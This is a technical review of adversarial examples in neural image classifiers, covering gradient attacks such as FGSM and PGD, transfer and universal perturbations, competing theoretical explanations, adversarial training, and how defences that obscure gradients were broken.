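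An attack counts as successful only if the network classifies the original input correctly and the changed input incorrectly, and the change stays within the perturbation budget ε in a stated norm. Without a budget, swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog would count. If the budget is too large, no network can pass the test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

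Some researchers scale the limit on a perturbation's size to the size of the input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, require ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖x‖₂, where δ is the perturbation and x is the input. They focus on small limits because the limits that are now conventional allow changes that people can easily see.

The definition also assumes that y is still correct for x + δ. On MNIST's handwritten digits, an L2 budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, which could add the bar that makes a 1 into a 7. A network that then answered 7 would be right, but the formula would count its answer as an error. The budget therefore has to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label.

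Experiments use a guided search because checking every allowed change is impossible. According to Mu and Lim, even an MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours.

### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that made the network answer l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

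c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

and adjusted c until the network gave the wrong answer. They tried small networks on MNIST, the convolutional network AlexNet on photographs from ImageNet, and a network with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube. The search succeeded for every image they tried. On AlexNet the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

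One of the MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and misclassified 1.64% of normal test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

The perturbations also sometimes fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Perturbations made for the first network fooled the second on 5.9% of test images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel raised the rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

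In the same year, security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first published in 2013). An attacker can easily add keywords but can't remove them without risking damage to the file, so the attacks only added keywords, up to a set limit. A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the detector's weights, when the researchers trained a surrogate model on just 100 files labelled by the detector and designed the attack against that model.

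Neural networks seemed much more robust in these tests than they were. Their output was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped early. Adding a term that pulled the attack towards typical harmless files let the search continue. A gradient attack can therefore fail because the network's output is flat, even if the network isn't robust.

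### The one-step sign attack

The search used by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient calculation. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th input value. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

If no input value may change by more than ε, each term of the sum can be maximised separately. The attack raises a value by ε where the slope is positive and lowers it by ε where the slope is negative:

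δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

This increases the approximate loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the L-infinity budget. With an L2 budget, the best change is proportional to the gradient itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. The table shows their results and one from Mądry and colleagues. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. "Confidence" is the average probability that the network gave to its wrong answers.

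| Data and network | ε | Error rate under attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-layer softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional network (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 | 93.6% | – |

The last network had a 0.8% error rate on unchanged images. The MNIST changes are visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

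The sign attack is exact for a linear two-class model, but in a deep network the slopes change as the input changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32. A budget 16 times larger should raise the error rate much more than that. One long step in the direction of the initial slopes probably misses many errors that a more careful search would find.

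### Taking many steps

Mądry and colleagues therefore used an attack that recalculates the gradient after every short step:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" limits every component of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and each update changed every pixel value by 2 levels.

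Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, even though the perturbations were far apart and nearly perpendicular. So an image has many different adversarial examples that are about equally harmful. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but their restarts can't rule out a rare, much more harmful perturbation.

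Attacks that take more steps cause more errors. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues also mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a budget at which an attacker could turn every image grey. Only a weak attack could leave accuracy that high, and the earlier paper had used only the one-step method. Tests of defences now use stronger suites that combine several attacks.

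### Undefended networks in 2025 and 2026

Networks with ordinary training still fail these tests. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 94.85% of unchanged images, but only 0.01% after ten steps of PGD and none after twenty. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim described the problem as still unresolved after more than a decade.

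Newer systems that answer questions about images are also vulnerable, though the measured damage can be smaller. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used PGD on the image input of two such models and reduced the accuracy of both, with changes of at most 16 brightness steps. For one of the two, Llama 3.2 Vision, the loss of accuracy levelled off at around 10 percentage points as the allowed change grew. Its remaining correct answers may be hard to change, or the attack may have failed to find errors that exist, as probably happened with the one-step attack on ImageNet.

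### Why the worst change is so much worse than noise

A linear model shows how a tiny change per pixel can add up. Its output is w·x, the sum of n input values multiplied by n weights. Suppose every weight has the same size m, with some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by

ε × m × n

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value moves up or down by ε. The contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance nε²m², so the typical change in output is

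ε × m × √n

The attack therefore moves the output √n times as far as noise of the same size per pixel does. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has n = 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388.

The section on divergence uses m = 1/√n to keep sums at a standard size. At this scale, changing every input value by one brightness step out of 255 moves the output by 1.5 in the worst case, and typically by 0.004 if each value randomly goes up or down. Repeating the random trial doesn't help much in finding large changes, because even a tenth of the worst-case change would be 39 standard deviations from the mean.

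The factor depends on the weights and the type of noise:

- If the weights differ in size, the worst case is ε times the sum of their absolute values, and the typical random change is ε times their L2 norm. The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal, and falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero.
- If the noise is spread evenly between −ε and ε, its variance is a third as large, and the factor for equal weights rises to 672.
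- If both changes have the same L2 norm, the factor is √n for any weights, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along w.

Experiments also show that random changes cause far fewer errors than attacks. The ResNet-18 in *PRBench* that failed on every image under PGD kept its correct answer for 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, and for 47% of those of up to 0.12. Training on noise is also a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images in which every pixel moved randomly up or down by ε, and the sign attack still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for training without the noise.

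The calculation shows that even a simple function can be sensitive to small input changes, but it doesn't prove that deep networks fail for this reason. There are several competing explanations, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

### One pattern for many images and networks

For a two-class linear model, the best perturbation is the same for every image of a class, because the slopes of the output are the weights. Deep networks have different slopes at every image, yet a single pattern can change their predictions on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) computed one barely visible pattern for each of several ImageNet networks and added it to 50,000 validation images. The patterns changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the images for two of the networks,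 and of nearly 80% for versions of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. These percentages are fooling rates, which count any change of label, including on images the network had already misclassified.

Random patterns fool networks much less often than adversarial ones. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports fooling rates of 34–51% on ImageNet networks for its patterns and 8–10% for random ones.

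Universal patterns also transfer to other networks, though they fool them less often. In *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), a pattern made for the network VGG-F fooled it on 81.6% of images and four other networks on 39–48%. The method creates the pattern from the network alone, without training images.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how well perturbations made separately for each image transfer between networks, using 2,000 ImageNet images. They created the altered images by attacking four small networks, then tested them on eight larger ones, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness steps. Their attack averages gradients over versions of the image from nearly black to full brightness, which helps it transfer. Average accuracy among undefended networks fell from about 78% to 33%.

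Attacks were much more effective when transferred between similar networks. Attacks made on a small DenseNet reduced a larger DenseNet's accuracy to 8%, while those made on MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 84% to 60%.

Attacks made on adversarially trained networks, which have learned from perturbed images, transferred even better. They reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 27% and that of other adversarially trained networks from about 64% to 13%. Attacks made on undefended networks left the adversarially trained ones at 48% accuracy. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same object-level features, but their direct evidence is a few maps showing which pixels influence the output.

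Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so they can't be mainly accidents of one network's random starting weights. If they were, averaging over several networks should also remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds, but the ensemble still had an error rate of 87.9% on examples designed to attack just one of the twelve.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The higher agreement with the linear classifier supports a shared linear component, but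 linearity can't explain all of the agreement, because 54.3% is far above the 11% expected if the wrong digits were chosen at random.

The harmful directions may also be fairly few. Johnson and Rim used an MNIST network's weights and active units to identify a small set of input directions. Removing these directions from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. They studied very small perturbations, but when larger ones were allowed, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient, so a few directions cannot account for every attack.

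None of these experiments shows whether the common cause is the data or the training method. Even when Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, both halves came from the same source and both networks learned by gradient-based methods.

### The opposite fault

Adversarial examples expose unwarranted changes in a network's answer, but a network can also fail to change its answer when it should. In the linear example, a change δ of any size leaves the output exactly the same if w·δ = 0, which is true for all but one of the 150,528 independent directions. If a change along those directions turned one object into another, the model would not detect it.

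Robust accuracy can't detect this fault and may even reward it, because it counts the original label as correct even when a perturbation turns one digit into another. A classifier that outputs "3" for every input has no adversarial examples, since its output never changes on the 3s it classifies correctly. A less extreme case could arise in the MNIST tests of Mądry and colleagues. Their adversarially trained network kept fairly good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, although they note that such changes could confuse even a person.

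In a simpler test, with no object in the image, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, it gave one digit a probability above one half, although it could have spread its probability evenly over the ten digits. Training on noise images reduced this error rate to zero, but a single gradient-sign step applied to the noise could still make the network classify the noise as a digit.

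## Explanations of input sensitivity: theorems and controlled tests

### Sensitivity before training

Convolutional networks are sensitive to small input changes even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. For an input x with d values, most of them not close to zero, they proved that one gradient step of length proportional to ‖x‖/√d flips the sign with probability at least 95%. The constant of proportionality depends on the network's design. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.26% of ‖x‖.

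The proof shows that, with high probability, the output is no larger than some constant a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to cross zero. The bound on the gradient's change states precisely the near-linear behaviour that lets many tiny input changes add up. A random linear classifier needs a step of about the same length, so convolution gives no extra protection.

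The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't grow much through the network, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Its biggest limitation is that it assumes random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned any correct answers that a small input change could overturn, and training could in principle make the output large and its slopes small around real images. The theorem doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to do this.

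### Concentration of measure

Another group of theorems applies to any classifier, trained or not, as long as the inputs are spread out in a particular way. Concentration of measure means that a smooth function of many random variables stays close to its average. Suppose the d input values are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so that a typical input has length 1. If a function f never changes faster than its input, then

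P(|f(x) − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified input. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of inputs, this distance is zero with probability μ, and the inequality limits its average to √(2 ln(2/μ)/d). With 150,528 input values and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most 0.8% of the input's length. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to 1.4%.

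*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that human vision is accurate and unaffected by small perturbations, so an accurate and robust classifier exists for many image tasks. The calculated limit would apply to people too, so real photographs probably don't fill their space in the way the calculation assumes.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ for each input. A non-robust feature is useful on normal inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the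 wrong class. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

To test whether such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true class.
3. They perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to the new class.
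4. They stored the perturbed image with the new class as its label.

A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat" while still looking like a dog. For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5, or about two brightness levels per pixel value. New networks were then trained from scratch on these images and tested on the original test images with the true labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
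|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test, because the visible content of every training image is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible content would label every dog "cat" and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the new class. These patterns help on unseen images, so they can't be accidents of the training sample.

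The random version is weaker evidence because a perturbation towards "cat" may also add faint traces of robust, cat-like features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy on randomly relabelled data to such traces. This explanation is much less plausible under the fixed rule, because robust features then mostly favour the wrong answer.

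In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each target image, they changed a randomly chosen image until it produced almost the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it the target's label. Networks trained normally on these images had good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When the researchers made the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy was again good but robustness almost disappeared. Both sets had images of the same size, so high dimension alone can't explain the sensitivity.

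Fragile patterns also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Of five network designs trained on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50, those that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

How much networks use these fragile patterns depends on training. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, added a second task to the training of face-recognition networks. At each step, they perturbed a face towards another person's identity and rewarded the network for naming that other person. They wanted to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in the training data, and the attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks kept competitive accuracy but became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Fragile patterns alone were not enough for competitive accuracy,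 which also required the normal loss.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without using any pattern that helps on real images. His attack on a network f pushes an image towards a wrong class t while ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ pull it towards its true class y. It minimises

loss(f, x, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x, y)

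A pattern that really indicates class t should influence the other ten networks too, so the second term removes it. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels. In the relabelled set, each image's new label is the next class in the list.

| Measurement | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
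| Same image fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled set, network answers with the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled set, network answers with the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack works almost as well on its target, but its examples hardly transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. It learned to associate the visible content with its shifted label. Even when trained on PGD examples, a new network followed the visible content more often than the fragile patterns, although the order reversed with an L2 budget of 2.5, so the balance depends on the attack.

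Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. They claim that useful fragile patterns exist, so fixing every other fault would still leave networks vulnerable. Nakkiran's results support the view that removing all fragile patterns from the data might also leave them vulnerable.

Nakkiran also constructed a data set that has no fragile features by any reasonable definition. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with pixel values within 0.1 of −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier tolerates any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

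Fitting the wrong labels did not strictly require so much sensitivity. Two such images of the same colour almost always differ by more than 0.18 in at least one pixel, so a flexible enough function could give the wrong answer only very close to the mislabelled images and still tolerate changes of about 0.09 on test images. The question is how many weights a network needs to represent such a function.

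### The cost of fitting noisy labels smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on that number. Suppose a network with p weights fits n examples of dimension d better than the noise in their labels should allow. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of L2 change in its input. Then, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the noise and the closeness of the fit,

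L ≥ √(nd/p)

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd weights, whereas merely fitting the labels takes about n.

The argument starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data, whose labels are randomly +1 or −1. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on most inputs, so either the set where it equals +1 or the set where it equals −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

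MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives between 0.9 and 9 million weights. They compare this range with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at around 200,000 weights and was still improving at 3 million. The jump came at fewer weights than the estimate predicts, but at more than the 60,000 given by the traditional rule of one weight per example.

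Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns training error and L2 changes, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity changes. MNIST also has few wrong labels, and without label noise the theorem doesn't apply, because a small network might fit the data smoothly. Their similar estimate for ImageNet was 10 to 100 billion weights, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

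Later work has tested the assumptions:

- **Size of the weights.** The law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that it holds for two-layer ReLU networks without any such limit, up to one logarithmic factor.
- **Distribution of the inputs.** Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, provided that the number of weights is not too large relative to n. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary bounded inputs, but its limit of about √(n/p) no longer contains the factor d.

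Having enough weights doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites a theoretical study in which one type of model, with random and fixed hidden features, is non-robust at every size. The law also applies only once the network starts to fit the noise, so stopping training early can avoid it. Nakkiran's black and white images are an example.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, making them robust could make them less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which this is unavoidable in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1. One input value equals y with 95% probability, and each of d other values is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1.

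With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak value is almost useless by itself. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 changes the mean to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The shift hardly affects the single strong value, because that value is always close to ±1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a normal accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this problem. A classifier with 99% normal accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that relies on the strong value alone gets 95% on both measures. More training data can't help, because the limit applies to every classifier.

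Real networks show a similar pattern. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed inputs when training sets were small, especially with MNIST, but reduced it when they were full-sized. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the L-infinity change needed to fool a network falls from about 0.033 to 0.016 as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. This is only a correlation, since the networks also differed in design.

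Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that the constructed problem has overlapping classes, while real image classes are well separated. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
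|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. The smallest distance is always at least three times the budget. Suppose a classifier compared each input with every possible image of each class and chose the class of the nearest one. If the classes are at least 2r apart, changing an image by less than r can't alter the classifier's output. Such a classifier would be both accurate and robust, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the task.

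The objection shows convincingly that such a classifier can exist, but it doesn't provide a way to learn one. No one has every possible image of a dog, and the training image nearest to a new image may belong to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated the objection, arguing that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, a network that gets its accuracy from fragile features will lose some of that accuracy when training takes those features away.

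### Too little data

Robustness may take more examples to learn than accuracy does. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for two overlapping Gaussian classes under L-infinity attack. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, robustness required at least order √d times as many examples as accuracy, where d is the input dimension.

Accuracy under attack can require more training data than accuracy on unaltered inputs, as a simple case shows. Suppose each of 10,000 input values equals the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get its weights, and classifies new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. A single training example is enough for more than 99.9% accuracy on new inputs, because the noise in the weights largely cancels out in that sum. An attacker who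 can move each value by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change according to its weight, so that the effects of the noise add up, and accuracy under attack falls almost to zero. With 25 training examples, the weights are much less noisy and accuracy under attack is nearly 100%.

This kind of error can't explain why attacks transfer. A second classifier trained on a different example has independent noise in its weights. An attack designed for the first classifier lowers the second's average score by only about 8%, so the second classifier remains more than 99.9% accurate. The relabelling experiment is further evidence against this version of the account, because noise in the weights would not help classify new images.

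*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on noisy weights. It constructs a family of tasks in which the sign of one fragile input value always gives the correct label. The robust input values also determine the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task. A linear classifier labels every unperturbed test input correctly, and for each task there is a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. Yet any learning algorithm achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average, because it has too little training data to learn the robust rule. Attacks would transfer between networks trained on the same task, because they all share a fragile value that does predict the label.

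### Packing many features into few dimensions

The remaining explanation is superposition, in which a layer with n dimensions represents more than n features, each as a direction in activation space. More than n directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because most features are absent from any given input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker activates many interfering features a little, so that their effects add up on one target feature.

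This was tested in a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. If W holds the compression weights, the sum of their squares divided by 20, ‖W‖²/20, estimates the number of features per dimension, because each represented feature has a direction of length about 1. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

Making features rarer in the data increases superposition, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with different feature frequencies and attacked each with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making networks robust changes superposition. At a given feature frequency, adversarial training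 reduced the number of features per dimension, and an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as a robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could not count features directly in an image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, and it improved with the strength of that training. They interpret this as less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, but one-step attacks barely changed it.

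The causal evidence is good for the small network but incomplete for the image network. The small network's task is to copy its input, so it has no labels to overfit and no fragile patterns to exploit, which leaves few possible causes other than interference. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs used to measure robustness, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend. In ResNet-18, they changed robustness and observed a proxy for superposition, but could not test the effect of changing superposition on robustness. They acknowledge that they therefore don't know how much of the effect is due to superposition.

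The ResNet-18 result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to represent, so an autoencoder should approximate its activations more easily.

### Which experiment could separate them

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network can be nearly linear around an image and also rely on a fragile but real pattern in the data because it had too few examples to learn a robust rule. Superposition could then make the same network more vulnerable by letting an attacker activate that pattern through unrelated ones. Researchers disagree about which change would make an ordinary network robust.

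Synthetic images with a known list of features would allow a direct test. Researchers could start with one ordinary training recipe and make three changes separately, keeping normal accuracy about the same:

- **Replace each fragile feature with an equally predictive robust one.** The number of features stays the same, so a large gain in robustness would favour the account based on fragile features.
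- **Give the network enough dimensions for every feature.** The fragile features remain in the data, so a gain would favour superposition. The researchers would have to check that the wider network had not learned additional features.
- **Add many more examples without changing the features.** A gain would favour the version of the sample-size account based on noisy weights. To test the version based on a hidden robust rule, they would need to repeat the comparison with adversarial training, because ordinary training can keep using the fragile value however much data it has.

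The second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues resembles the first of these changes, but their altered images may also have contained fewer features, which would reduce superposition too. A related test on real data would compare, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation from PGD with the smallest from Nakkiran's attack. If the two are about the same size, removing fragile features would leave networks almost as easy to attack as before.

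## Tests of defences

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has withstood attempts to break it better than any other practical defence. Instead of the average loss on the original inputs, it minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here E is the average over training examples x with labels y. In a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and output w·x, the one-step sign attack solves the inner maximum exactly. It lowers y(w·x) by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so a weight is useful only if it contributes more than the attacker can take away. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, each weak input value contributes 0.03 per unit of weight and the attacker can take away 0.06, so its best weight is zero.

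Deep networks have no such formula, so training approximates the maximum with PGD. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch and move each input to a random point within its budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and take K attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs.

Step 3 is correct even though it leaves out how the worst perturbation δ depends on the weights, because at an exact maximum a small shift in δ doesn't change the loss to first order. If the attack stops short of the maximum, the update is only approximately correct.

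In adversarial training, the attack accounts for most of the computation. If a forward pass takes one unit of work, computing the gradients with respect to the activations takes another, and computing those with respect to the weights takes a third. An ordinary update needs all three, but an attack step needs only the first two. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take 23 units, or 7.7 times the work of an ordinary update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a factor of 9 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* for a version that also trains on the unperturbed images.

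### Defences that only hid their gradients

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that others seriously tried to break have failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

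| Defence | Why gradient attacks failed | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | The input passes through a staircase function with zero slope | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Each gradient reflects only one random choice | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long computation cleans the image first | 46% | 9% |

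Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually does not change the encoding, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged but replaced this step function with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. For PixelDefend, the backward pass treated the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. For random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random choices.

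Adding a defence of this kind to adversarial training can even make a network less robust. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

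- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

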